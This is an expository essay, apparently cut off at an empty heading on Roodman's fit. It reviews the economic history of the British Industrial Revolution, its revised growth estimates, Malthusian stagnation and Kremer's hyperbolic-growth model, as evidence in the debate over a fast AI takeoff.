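# The Industrial Revolution as a precedent for an intelligence explosion

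## The shift from farming to industry after 1760, and how growth is measured

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from an economy of farms and hand tools to one of machines, factories and coal. It began in Britain around 1760 and later reached much of the world. Output per person had hardly grown for most of history, but in the countries that industrialised its growth settled at one to two per cent a year. People who forecast artificial intelligence argue about the period because it is the best-recorded case of a change in the rate of growth. Some of them expect a fast takeoff, meaning a passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability in months or less, and they cite eighteenth-century Britain as evidence that such breaks happen. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how sharp the British break was, and economic historians have changed their views on this considerably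 since 1980.

### Machines, coal and towns

The cotton industry changed fastest. Around 1764 James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built the spinning jenny, an early model of which let one worker spin eight threads at once. Richard Arkwright patented a spinning frame in 1769 and had it running on water power in a Derbyshire mill two years later. By 1815 the British cotton industry produced about 23 times as much as in 1770. Iron output grew about four and a half times over the same 45 years, helped by Henry Cort's 1784 method for refining iron with coal instead of charcoal. Most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 per cent.

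*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025) dates the steam engine to 1712, the year Thomas Newcomen used one to pump water out of a mine in the English Midlands. It burned so much fuel that it was hardly worth using away from a coal mine. James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, cut fuel use by more than half, and from the 1780s his engines could drive machinery as well as pump water. British coal output rose from about 3 million tons a year in 1700 to about 30 million in 1830, the year the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened.

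Much of the movement of British workers out of farming came before 1760. Farming's share of working men fell from 64 to 42 per cent between 1600 and 1740, according to the University of Cambridge's *Nation of makers*, which reports research by the historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor. The share who made goods rose from 28 to 42 per cent in the seventeenth century alone. According to the Economic History Society's *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911*, the steady decline of farm work then paused from about 1730 to 1801, the decades of the spinning jenny and Watt's engine. The evidence for those decades is indirect. Sebastian Keibek used wills and probate inventories (lists of what a dead person owned) and had to correct for their over-representation of the rich. Still, the order of events seems clear enough. Many of the people whose work the machines changed were already making things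 by hand, and Campop (2025), a Cambridge research group on population history, describes 1750 to 1850 as industrialisation by technology, after two centuries of industrialisation by labour.

Towns grew later and faster. The share of England's population living in settlements of at least 10,000 people rose from about 13 per cent in 1700 to 43 per cent in 1870, according to Paolo Malanima's figures, reproduced in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010).

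Belgium followed Britain in the first decades of the nineteenth century, then France, the German states and the United States, and Japan after 1868. Broadberry and colleagues put output per person in 1850 at about $2,720 in Britain, $1,840 in Belgium, $1,430 in Germany, $1,290 in Sweden and $590 in India, where it had fallen from about $750 in 1650. These figures are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts growth in both Britain and Sweden at around 1.5 per cent a year over the past two hundred years, although Sweden's output per person in 1850 was less than half of Britain's.

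### Output, productivity and doubling times

A country's output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of all the goods and services it produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Output per person, which is output divided by population, is the usual measure of living standards. Total output can double without any rise in living standards if the population also doubles. The growth rate of total output is very close to the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's population grew by 0.83 per cent a year and its output per person by 0.48 per cent, so total output grew by about 1.31 per cent a year.

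Doubling times make growth rates this small easier to picture. Something that grows at a constant percentage rate doubles in about 70 divided by that rate. (The 70 is 100 times the natural logarithm of 2, rounded up from 69.3.) English output per person grew by 0.20 per cent a year from the 1270s to 1700, so it took 350 years, or about fourteen generations, to double. British output per person grew by 1.20 per cent a year between the 1830s and the 1860s, a rate that doubles it in 58 years, or about two generations.

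Productivity is the output that people get from given amounts of land, labour and capital, capital being machines, buildings, livestock and the like. Economists call it total factor productivity. Nobody observes it directly; they subtract the growth of the inputs from the growth of output and call the remainder productivity growth. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, does this with a standard formula that gives land no separate term:

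growth of output = s × growth of capital + (1 − s) × growth of labour + growth of productivity

Here s is the share of national income that goes to profits, which Crafts sets at 0.40 for the period up to 1830. From 1800 to 1830 capital grew by 1.59 per cent a year, hours worked by 1.33 and output by 1.62. Growth in capital and hours accounts for 0.4 × 1.59 + 0.6 × 1.33, or 1.43 percentage points of the growth in output, which leaves 0.19 per cent a year for productivity growth.

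A remainder also includes any errors in the other terms. Crafts considers the figures for hours worked not very reliable, and notes that by Hans-Joachim Voth's rival estimates, hours rose so much between 1760 and 1800 that output per hour would have fallen.

### How historians rebuild the accounts

Nobody compiled national accounts in 1270 or 1760, so Broadberry and colleagues estimate what each branch of the economy produced, value it and add it up. For wheat in 1300, they multiply 2.43 million acres by a yield of about 8 bushels an acre, after setting aside seed, to get about 19.4 million bushels. Medieval yields come from manorial accounts, the records that stewards kept of lords' estates. From the sixteenth century they use probate inventories, and from the early eighteenth century farmers' own account books. They then deduct the oats and pulses that working animals ate. For milk, meat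 and wool, they multiply the number of animals by the share producing and the yield per animal.

Estimates of industrial output before 1700 rely more on indirect measures. The team uses weights of tin and bar iron, and shipments of coal from north-eastern ports. It estimates woollen cloth output from English wool production minus raw wool exports, and printing output from the number of new book titles. The evidence for services is thinner still, so the team assumes that housing and domestic service grew in line with population. It weights the branches by their share in the value of output, fixes the absolute level with a table of transactions between industries in 1841, and divides by population. The population evidence is much patchier before 1541 than after.

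Some of this is guesswork, and Broadberry and colleagues flag most of it. They use lords' land to represent all land, though one historian thinks peasants got yields about 11 per cent higher. The manorial accounts run out in 1492 and the inventories start in 1553, so they fill the gap with a demand equation. One check on the estimates is whether people could have lived on the food they imply. For the 1270s, they imply about 1,530 kilocalories a day per person from field crops and animals, close to the 1,500 or so that the team reckons farms had to supply on top of gardens, poultry and wild food. For the 1310s, the decade of the Great Famine, the figure falls to about 1,330. This check supports the food estimates but does little to confirm the industrial and service figures, which account for most of the measured rise in living standards.

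The rise itself is disputed. Gregory Clark, using wages and rents, finds long stagnation rather than slow growth, and *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that productivity growth began only in 1600. Broadberry and colleagues published a revised series in their 2015 book, *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, and kept their main medieval finding that output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700.

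### How the revisions slowed the Industrial Revolution down

Much of the argument about growth after 1700 was over how much weight to give each industry. Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of British industry had data for branches that made up only 56 per cent of industrial output. He scaled these up to represent the whole, which roughly doubled the weight of cotton and iron. Cotton grew by about 7 per cent a year between 1770 and 1815. At a weight of 6 per cent of industry, it adds 0.4 percentage points a year to industrial growth; at 12 per cent, it adds 0.8. The scaling in effect treated the slower-growing trades that Hoffmann had no data for, which employed far more people, as if they had grown as fast as the ones he covered.

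Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley noticed this independently in the early 1980s. In *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), Harley calculated new indices in which industry grew about a third more slowly in the decades around 1800 than in the estimates then current. Historians know the later level of output fairly well, so slower growth implies a higher starting point. Harley put mid-eighteenth-century industrial output at nearly twice the accepted figure, which means Britain was more industrial before the Industrial Revolution than historians had thought.

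A separate mistake inflated the national totals. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole converted money incomes into real output with an unsuitable price index, and Charles Feinstein built his 1981 productivity estimates on their work. He estimated that from 1801 to 1830 output grew by 2.7 per cent a year and productivity by 1.3 per cent. Using the series that Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015, Crafts puts output growth at 1.62 per cent, two-fifths lower, and productivity growth at 0.19 per cent, about six-sevenths lower.

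The growth rates by period in the 2010 paper, which run between ten-year averages, look like this. The doubling times are simple division.

| Period | Total output, % a year | Population, % a year | Output per person, % a year | Doubling time of output per person, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1270–1700 (England) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 350 |
| 1700–1760 (Britain) | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 333 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 350 |
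| 1780–1801 | 1.66 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 125 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.86 | 1.44 | 0.42 | 167 |
| 1830–1870 | 2.40 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 58 |

Between 1760 and 1780, conventionally the first twenty years of the Industrial Revolution, output per person grew no faster than it had on average since the Middle Ages. Growth picked up after 1780, slowed again after 1801, and reached a rate that would look respectable today only after 1830. Total output accelerated earlier and more smoothly, because population growth sped up at the same time. W. W. Rostow, an American economist, had popularised the idea of a British "take-off" in the two decades after 1783. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviews the later research and concludes that growth accelerated gradually, without a take-off.

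The new figures also show how narrow the early growth was. Between 1801 and 1830 industrial output grew by 2.87 per cent a year, services by 1.67 and farming by 0.84, and a few branches of industry grew fastest. Because these branches were a small part of the economy, even their spectacular machines did not raise the national average much. Crafts estimates that steam added almost nothing to productivity before 1830. However, more people already worked in industry by 1750 than the scholars of the 1980s assumed, so fewer joined it afterwards, and output per industrial worker must have risen faster than those scholars thought. Crafts accepts this in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, but his revised rate is still below what writers before the 1980s had claimed.

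Yearly growth in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution was low by modern standards. Britain's total output grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1780 and 1800, compared with 3.36 per cent from 1950 to 1973 and 2.88 per cent from 1995 to 2007, though only 0.95 per cent from 2007 to 2016. Output per person had also grown about as fast or faster in earlier periods. The plague of 1348–49 cut England's population from 4.8 million to 2.6 million, and with fewer people sharing the same land, output per person grew by 0.73 per cent a year from the 1340s to the 1400s, faster than in Britain between 1780 and 1801. In the second half of the seventeenth century it grew by 0.57 per cent a year, about the same rate as in the age of Watt and Arkwright.

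But the medieval burst ended, and output per person fell by 0.44 per cent a year between the 1450s and the 1480s. In the 1650s it was still roughly a tenth lower than it had been two centuries before. Steinsson writes that growth in places such as ancient Greece and Rome also petered out after a few hundred years, while Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, writes that such episodes lasted no more than a few generations. After 1780 British output per person kept growing while the population also grew by more than one per cent a year, a combination that England had not seen in the previous five centuries. Over two hundred years, growth of 0.20 per cent a year raises income per person by about half, while growth of 1.5 per cent a year multiplies it nearly twentyfold.

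## The long stagnation before 1760 and the role of land

Growth in medieval and early modern England kept running into a limit that growth after 1780 escaped. Most explanations of the limit start from land, because farmers could drain and clear it but could not create much more of it. "Stagnation" can describe living standards, population or technology, and any of these can stagnate without the others. Living standards stagnate when output per person, or the real wage (what a day's pay will buy), stops rising. Population stagnates when births and deaths roughly balance. Technology stagnates when productivity is flat.

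Jack Goldstone (2021) points out in *Dating the Great Divergence* that China's output per person around 1700 was about what it had been in 1020, but its population had grown from about 50 million to 150 million, so the economy had tripled in size. In England, the population halved between 1300 and 1450 and wages rose steeply, though people had probably not become any better at producing things. Holland's total output never rose more than 2 per cent above its 1640s peak for more than a century, and its population fell by about a tenth between the 1670s and the 1750s.

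### Land, people and wages

The English economist Thomas Malthus explained in 1798 how living standards could stand still for centuries. When incomes rise, he argued, births go up and deaths go down, so the population grows. More people then live off the same land, so each produces less and incomes fall back. Economists call an economy Malthusian if population growth absorbs its gains in output in this way.

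The effect of population on wages fits into one equation, which Bouscasse and colleagues use to date the start of English productivity growth:

W = (1 − α) A (Z/L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the amount of land and L is the amount of labour. The land share, α, is the percentage by which output rises when land increases by one per cent. The equation follows from assuming that output equals A × Z^α × L^(1−α) and that employers pay workers what the last worker they hire adds to output. Bouscasse and colleagues keep Z fixed, so land per worker, Z/L, falls whenever the workforce grows.

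Suppose α is 0.5 and a plague kills half the workforce. Each survivor has twice as much land, so wages rise by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 41 per cent. Total output falls by only 29 per cent, because the survivors can give up the worst fields. With α at 0.2, the same plague would raise wages by only 15 per cent, and if land did not matter at all, wages would not rise.

If productivity doubles instead, wages double at first. Families then grow, and each extra worker lowers the wage a little. With α at 0.5, the wage is back where it started once the population has quadrupled. Someone who compared only the starting and final wages would miss the growth in both productivity and population.

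The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, comes close to an experimental test of this equation because it cut the population for reasons that had little to do with wages. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s. They skip the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 legally capped wages at their old level, which may have held them down for a few years. They find that wages rose by about 0.7 per cent for every one per cent fall in the number of workers. This is more than their estimated land share of 0.54, because survivors with more land each were also worth equipping with more animals and tools, which raised wages further.

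Plague kept coming back, and wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

### When productivity began to grow

Bouscasse and colleagues take this return to the starting point as their main evidence that productivity had not grown. If English workers had become more productive between 1300 and 1630, the same number of them would have earned more in 1630. Later in the seventeenth century, wages rose above the old curve, so they were higher for any given population. With a fixed amount of land, that requires something else to improve.

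To estimate productivity, they take logarithms of the wage equation, which gives log A = log W + α log L, minus a constant. With a value for α and ten-year averages of wages and population, they can calculate productivity for each decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. They use Gregory Clark's wage series for unskilled building workers because these workers were freer to take or leave a job than villagers who owed work to a lord. The population figures come from the historian E. A. Wrigley and his colleagues from 1540 onwards, and before that from a trend that Clark drew from manorial records. They let average productivity growth change twice, once in 1810 and once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800, and estimate how likely each possible date is.

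Growth most likely began in 1600, though not by an overwhelming margin. The simplest version of the model gives a 59 per cent probability that it began before 1640 and a 73 per cent probability that it began before 1680. This is decent evidence against the view that growth began with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced the king and limited the crown's powers, but it leaves about a one in four chance that growth began after 1680.

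How fast productivity grew after that depends on what else goes into the model:

| Version of the model | Before 1600, % a decade | 1600–1800, % a decade | After 1810, % a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Adding capital, and a population that responds to wages | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Also letting the land share fall after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last row. Productivity doubles in about 350 years if it grows by 2 per cent a decade, and in about 140 years if it grows by 5 per cent.

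The estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. The economist Michael Kremer, who argues that more people produce more ideas, used figures in which world population grew by 0.6 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500. In a Malthusian economy with flat wages, productivity grows α times as fast as population, so with α at 0.7 his figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4 per cent a decade. Over 350 years that adds up to 15 per cent, which is too little to distinguish from zero with this method.

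The method's weakest assumption is probably the one about wages. If employers paid workers less than they produced, and the gap narrowed over the centuries, the narrowing would look like productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues accept this but expect the error to be small, because the change would have been slow. The estimates also depend on how many days people worked. The economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that people worked far fewer days a year after the Black Death, returned to the old level by the early seventeenth century, and kept increasing their days after that. Using these figures raises estimated productivity growth slightly, to 3 per cent a decade from 1600 and 6 per cent after 1810, but does not change the date when growth starts. Using other wage series, or the medieval population figures of Broadberry and colleagues, makes little difference.

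Clark gets a very different answer from much of the same material. He calculates productivity as a weighted average of changes in wages, rents and the return on capital, and in his series England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. That is hard to believe, since England had railways by then. Bouscasse and colleagues put productivity 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500, and the economic historian Robert Allen, who compared the inputs and outputs of farms, found a rise of 162 per cent in agriculture. Clark himself has called the swings in his series "quite inexplicable" unless they are measurement error. At least one is an error, a false drop of about 22 per cent between the 1540s and the 1550s in his 2010 series.

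### Coal and the shrinking importance of land

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. With a constant land share of 0.5, that growth alone would have cut wages by about 45 per cent, but wages rose. Either productivity was growing very fast, as in the first two rows of the table, or land had come to matter less, so that each extra worker lowered everyone else's pay by less.

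Wage and population data are not enough to tell which of these happened, so Bouscasse and colleagues also use land rents and the capital stock, for which they have figures from 1760. If land had kept its importance, the huge increase in workers and machines would have driven rents up steeply, because many more people would have been bidding for the same land. Rents rose only modestly, so they infer that land's share fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860. Over the same period, capital's share rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and labour's from 0.23 to 0.36. Allowing for this change lowers their estimate of productivity growth after 1810 from 16 to 5 per cent a decade.

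Bookkeeping accounts for part of the difference, as they acknowledge. Output grew just as fast however economists attribute the growth, but the attribution matters for judging whether people had begun to invent things much faster. On the preferred estimates, productivity growth did speed up after 1810, but much of the extra output came from removing a bottleneck.

They attribute the change mainly to coal. Before coal, nearly all energy came from the land, as fodder for horses and oxen, food for workers, and firewood. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, in which draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied 88 per cent of the total in 1560 and coal about 11 per cent. By 1850 coal supplied 92 per cent of a total that was 28 times as large. Energy from animals, people and firewood had only doubled, and England's own fields and woods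 could not have supplied the rest.

Wrigley's figures complicate the dating, however. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, twelve years before the first Newcomen engine, and 61 per cent in 1750. Bouscasse and colleagues describe steam as the main cause of land's decline and hold the land share constant until the 1760s because they have no earlier capital figures. If coal had been easing the pressure on land since the seventeenth century, some of the 2 per cent a decade that they count as productivity growth after 1600 may instead have come from reduced dependence on land, and early productivity growth would have been even slower.

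Land may also help explain Engels' Pause, the decades when British industry grew but wages did not. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, and in some series they stayed flat for a few decades more. Friedrich Engels argued in 1845 that capitalists were keeping the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that the workforce grew so fast that the shrinking amount of land per worker cancelled most of the gain in productivity. Allen, using different data and methods, also concludes that wages would not have stalled without population growth, but he partly blames slow investment. He argues that wages recovered when capital caught up with the number of workers, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues put more weight on land becoming less important to production. Their estimates suggest Engels was partly right, since capital's share of output rises, but labour's share rises by about as much while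 the landowners' share falls.

### A model of the switch

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) shows that living standards can take off without any change in the pace of invention. Its model economy has two ways of making the same good. One is like a family farm and uses land, labour and some capital. The other is like a factory and uses only labour and capital, as in Robert Solow's standard model of modern growth. Each method improves at a constant rate, about 0.1 per cent a year for the farm and 1.2 per cent for the factory.

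At first, factory methods are too unproductive to make a profit at the going wage and rental price of capital. Everyone farms, the population grows just fast enough to absorb each improvement, and wages stay flat. Factory methods keep improving while wages and the price of capital stay constant, so the first factory must eventually become profitable. As labour and capital then move from farms to factories, land limits the economy less and less, and output per worker begins to grow. Within three generations, or about a hundred years, farms employ less than one per cent of workers and capital.

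None of the model's settings changes when the factories open. The farmers' descendants are no more inventive than the farmers were, and living standards start to rise entirely because a different production method becomes profitable. The model also fits a fact that was not built into it. The value of American farmland fell from 88 per cent of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9 per cent in 1990, and land also loses value relative to output in the simulation.

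Hansen and Prescott's model is less convincing as history. It requires factory methods to improve by 1.2 per cent a year long before anyone uses them, but people learned to run cotton mills largely by running them. The switch away from farming is also too complete, because farming has almost vanished from the model a century after 1760, when Bouscasse and colleagues still find a land share of 0.29. The two teams disagree, too, about how much land mattered before the switch. Hansen and Prescott give land a share of only 0.3 in the farming economy, which implies that a fall of a third in the population would raise wages by less than 20 per cent. Yet they report that between 1410 and 1510, with the population about a third below trend, English wages were more than 50 per cent above normal. The higher estimate of Bouscasse and colleagues fits these figures better, although it leaves labour with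 a share of 0.23, far below the 0.6 that Hansen and Prescott assume.

### Golden ages that faded

Living standards sometimes rose before 1760. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, uses "efflorescence" for a period in which a pre-industrial society's population and living standards rose together. His cases include medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China. A cluster of improvements in farming, transport or trade starts a boom that lasts a few decades, and growth dies away once everyone has adopted the improvements.

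Holland is the best-documented case. Between the 1540s and the 1590s the Dutch built better ships, drained land, burned peat, used wind power and took over the Baltic trade. Output per person rose by about 56 per cent while the population rose by 37 per cent. Total output kept growing until the 1640s, but only as fast as the population. In the first years of the nineteenth century output per person was just 4.4 per cent above its level in the 1590s.

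In Goldstone's reading of the series by Broadberry and colleagues, almost all of England's growth in output per person between the 1270s and the 1750s came in two bursts, one after the Black Death and one in the late seventeenth century. The population fell during both. Without them, output per person in 1750 would have been only about 12 per cent higher than in 1270. Goldstone adds that the late seventeenth-century gains would have disappeared if the population had kept growing after 1650 at its earlier pace. That overstates his case, because the extra people would also have worked. Still, no pre-industrial country in his comparison rose much above about $1,800 per person in 1990 international dollars, a level northern Italy had reached by 1450.

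Such episodes fit Malthus's theory if population responds slowly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and their main estimate of the response is so small that they cannot rule out zero. After a plague, wages and population would have taken between 115 and 356 years to get halfway back to normal. If productivity grew by 3 per cent a decade, wages could therefore double before population growth caught up, and people could stay well off for centuries. How high wages can go depends on the land share. With the pre-industrial share, productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade would eventually have raised wages fourfold and no further. With the share they estimate for 1860, the same growth would have raised wages 18-fold, even if people had kept having more children as they got richer.

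Broadberry (2020), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, a reply to Goldstone's paper of the same title, objects that the word "efflorescence" covers two different patterns. In Italy and Spain, incomes rose and then fell back, leaving no long-run gain. In Britain and Holland after the Black Death, they rose and then stayed on a plateau, from which the next spell of growth started. Goldstone thinks plateaus were normal and that societies usually kept the gains from a golden age for several generations. Broadberry answers that, if so, incomes would have trended upwards through most of world history. This is a good argument against gains that last forever, but a weaker one against gains that fade over three or four centuries, which would look like a plateau in a few hundred years of data. Nobody can know whether Britain's plateau would have lasted without coal and cotton.

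They also disagree about the eighteenth century, where the evidence is better. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that farm output per head rose by 5.5 per cent between 1750 and 1800. Clark, Allen, and the team of Alessandro Nuvolari and Mattia Ricci all find that it fell by 25 to 35 per cent. Goldstone points out that the higher figures imply about 84 pounds of meat a year per person in Britain around 1800, slightly more than the beef and pork that the average person in China ate in 2018. Poor boys were also getting shorter in those decades, which would be surprising if they were eating better. He calculates that a 25 per cent fall in farm output per head would lower the estimate of annual growth in output per person between the 1750s and the 1800s from 0.39 to 0.20 per cent, about the medieval average.

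Goldstone is probably right about the food, but he draws too strong a conclusion from it. Britain's population was growing by 0.77 per cent a year in that half-century. In the wage equation, with α at 0.5, that alone would lower incomes by nearly 0.4 per cent a year. If output per person still rose by 0.20 per cent, better methods, more capital, longer hours and coal were together adding about 0.6 per cent a year. In earlier centuries, income had grown at the same rate while the population was nearly stationary. Broadberry similarly counts 0.20 per cent as modern growth because income and population were rising together.

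"Long stagnation, then takeoff" therefore describes English living standards better than English technology. Ordinary people's daily wages made no lasting gain before the seventeenth century and no rapid gain before the nineteenth. Technology started to improve about two centuries before wages took off, but so slowly that hardly anyone alive could have noticed. Much of the later break came when land stopped limiting output. The period is thus better evidence that growth can jump when a scarce input stops being a constraint than that invention can suddenly speed up. The argument that machines will remove the limit labour places on output, as coal did for land, relies on the first of those claims.

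## The hypothesis that growth sped up as the economy grew

Some economists think the Industrial Revolution was less of a break with the past than it seems. On their view, growth had been speeding up for thousands of years, because a bigger economy supports more people and more people invent more things. The acceleration only became noticeable in the eighteenth century. If they are right, the steady growth of the past century is the exception, and growth could speed up again without a new kind of event.

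### Growth that depends on size

In exponential growth the percentage rate stays the same however large the economy gets. If two countries each grow by 1 per cent a year, so does their combined output, and it makes no difference whether their people ever meet. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with size. The simplest version is

dY/dt = aY²

where Y is output and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

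Suppose output starts at 1 and initially grows by 0.1 per cent a year, which makes a equal to 0.001. The equation implies that 1/Y falls by a every year, so 1/Y = 1 − 0.001t after t years. It reaches a half after 500 years, a quarter after 750 and an eighth after 875. The first doubling of output therefore takes 500 years, the next 250 and the next 125. All the doublings fit into 1,000 years, because 500 + 250 + 125 and so on adds up to 1,000.

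| Years from the start | Output, hyperbolic | Growth rate, % a year | Output if growth had stayed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 750 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 875 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 937.5 | 16 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 968.75 | 32 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

For the first 900 years growth never exceeds 1 per cent a year, and over the next 90 it rises to 10 per cent. A historian with only the output figures would probably date a revolution to the last century or so, even though the same equation holds throughout. So a rise in growth that looks sudden is not enough to show that anything new happened.

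A more general form is dY/dt = sY^(1+B), where s is a constant and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential when B is 0, and the example above is the case where B is 1. If B is above zero, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, and output reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. Real output cannot become infinite, so an equation like this can describe at most a limited stretch of history.

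### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, makes the best-known economic argument for this kind of growth. A plough can work only one field at a time, but everyone can use the idea of the plough, and inventing it takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone will benefit from all of them.

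Kremer combines this with a Malthusian economy, in which better methods eventually support more people. The larger population has ideas faster, so the next increase in population can come sooner. Kremer's simplest version assumes that population adjusts at once. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English population took a century or more to adjust even halfway, but that is quick on a scale of ten thousand years.

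The argument applies to the world as a whole, or to regions that have no contact with each other. Belgium is rich despite its small population because it can use inventions from elsewhere.

The wage equation turns the argument into a condition for acceleration. If wages and the amount of land are fixed, the number of people, L, depends only on productivity, A, and the land share, α:

L ∝ A^(1/α)

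where ∝ means "is proportional to". The other half of the loop is how fast ideas arrive:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and λ is the effect of more people on the rate of ideas. It is 1 if twice as many people have ideas at twice the rate, less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work, and more than 1 if they learn from each other or specialise. Research difficulty, β, is how fast new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Since A is proportional to L^α, substituting it into the second equation gives

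growth rate of A ∝ L^(λ − αβ)

Growth accelerates if λ − αβ is above zero, which means that λ/α exceeds β. Growth is steady if the two are equal and slows if λ/α is smaller. This is because a 1 per cent improvement in methods raises the population by 1/α per cent, and the extra people raise the rate of ideas by λ/α per cent, but the improvement also makes the next ideas β per cent harder to find. The next improvement comes sooner if the first effect on ideas is larger, and later if the second is.

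Kremer's simplest version sets λ at 1 and β at 0, which makes population growth proportional to population, as in the worked example. If λ stays at 1 and the land share is a third, which Kremer considers generous, β would have to exceed 3 for growth to slow. With the land share of 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, β would have to exceed 1.85. One estimate of β for the modern United States is 3.1, though ideas may have been easier to find when there were fewer of them.

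Kremer also tries to estimate λ and β from the historical record. The population's growth rate has been roughly proportional to its size, so λ − αβ should be about 1. He also assumes that in modern advanced economies productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, which implies that λ is twice β. Solving the two equations gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, well within the range where growth accelerates. This is more an illustration than a measurement, because it requires λ and β to have stayed the same from the Stone Age to the twentieth century.

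Kremer concludes that the acceleration depended on the number of people. The population figures would also fit a model in which population had no effect on the growth of technology (λ = 0) and each invention made later ones much easier (β = −3). But in that model, the doubling of technology since the Second World War should have made it grow eight times as fast, and it has not. His conclusion matters for comparisons with AI because it means the loop he describes worked by adding minds, each as good at inventing as before.

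### What the population record shows

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. Over the whole record, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and this relationship accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in growth rates. When he let the exponent on population vary, his estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960.

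The fit depends heavily on the modern figures, where both population and its growth rate are far larger than before. The ancient figures are rough. Those before 200 BCE come from archaeology and anthropology, and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has studied this literature, doubts they can support any conclusion about acceleration. Kremer argues that ancient growth rates were certainly tiny, so even large proportional errors make little difference to the regression. This supports the claim that growth was much slower in prehistory than in 1900, but it does not show that growth rose smoothly in between.

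His other test compares isolated regions, so it does not depend on the timing of growth. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

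| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

In 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size made no difference, the four regions that still had people in 1500 would have a one in 24 chance of falling into this order.

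This is good evidence that population size matters, but it covers only a handful of places, and larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model matches the size of the effect less well. When Kremer sets it to reproduce the Old World's density, it predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. This setting also requires population to speed up growth more than six times as strongly as his regressions suggest.

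### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Three decades before Kremer, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures without using an economic model. In a 1960 article in *Science*, they predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, but the year came from the data. Their curve puts world population at about 180 billion divided by the number of years left until that date.

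For a few years population was above the curve. Growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, when the formula gave about 1.7 per cent. By 2020 growth had halved, while the formula gave about 15 per cent. In mid-2023 the world had 8.06 billion people, compared with more than 50 billion on the curve. The United Nations now expects population to peak in the mid-2080s.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they got richer, not because they ran out of food or room. The fall in births broke the part of the loop in which better technology produces more people. In Kremer's fuller model, income per person rises once technology improves faster than population can grow, and if richer families choose to have fewer children, population growth eventually falls. A hyperbola fitted to population alone cannot include this change, which is a reason to distrust the date it gives but not necessarily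 the explanation of the earlier acceleration.

### Roodman's fit to world output

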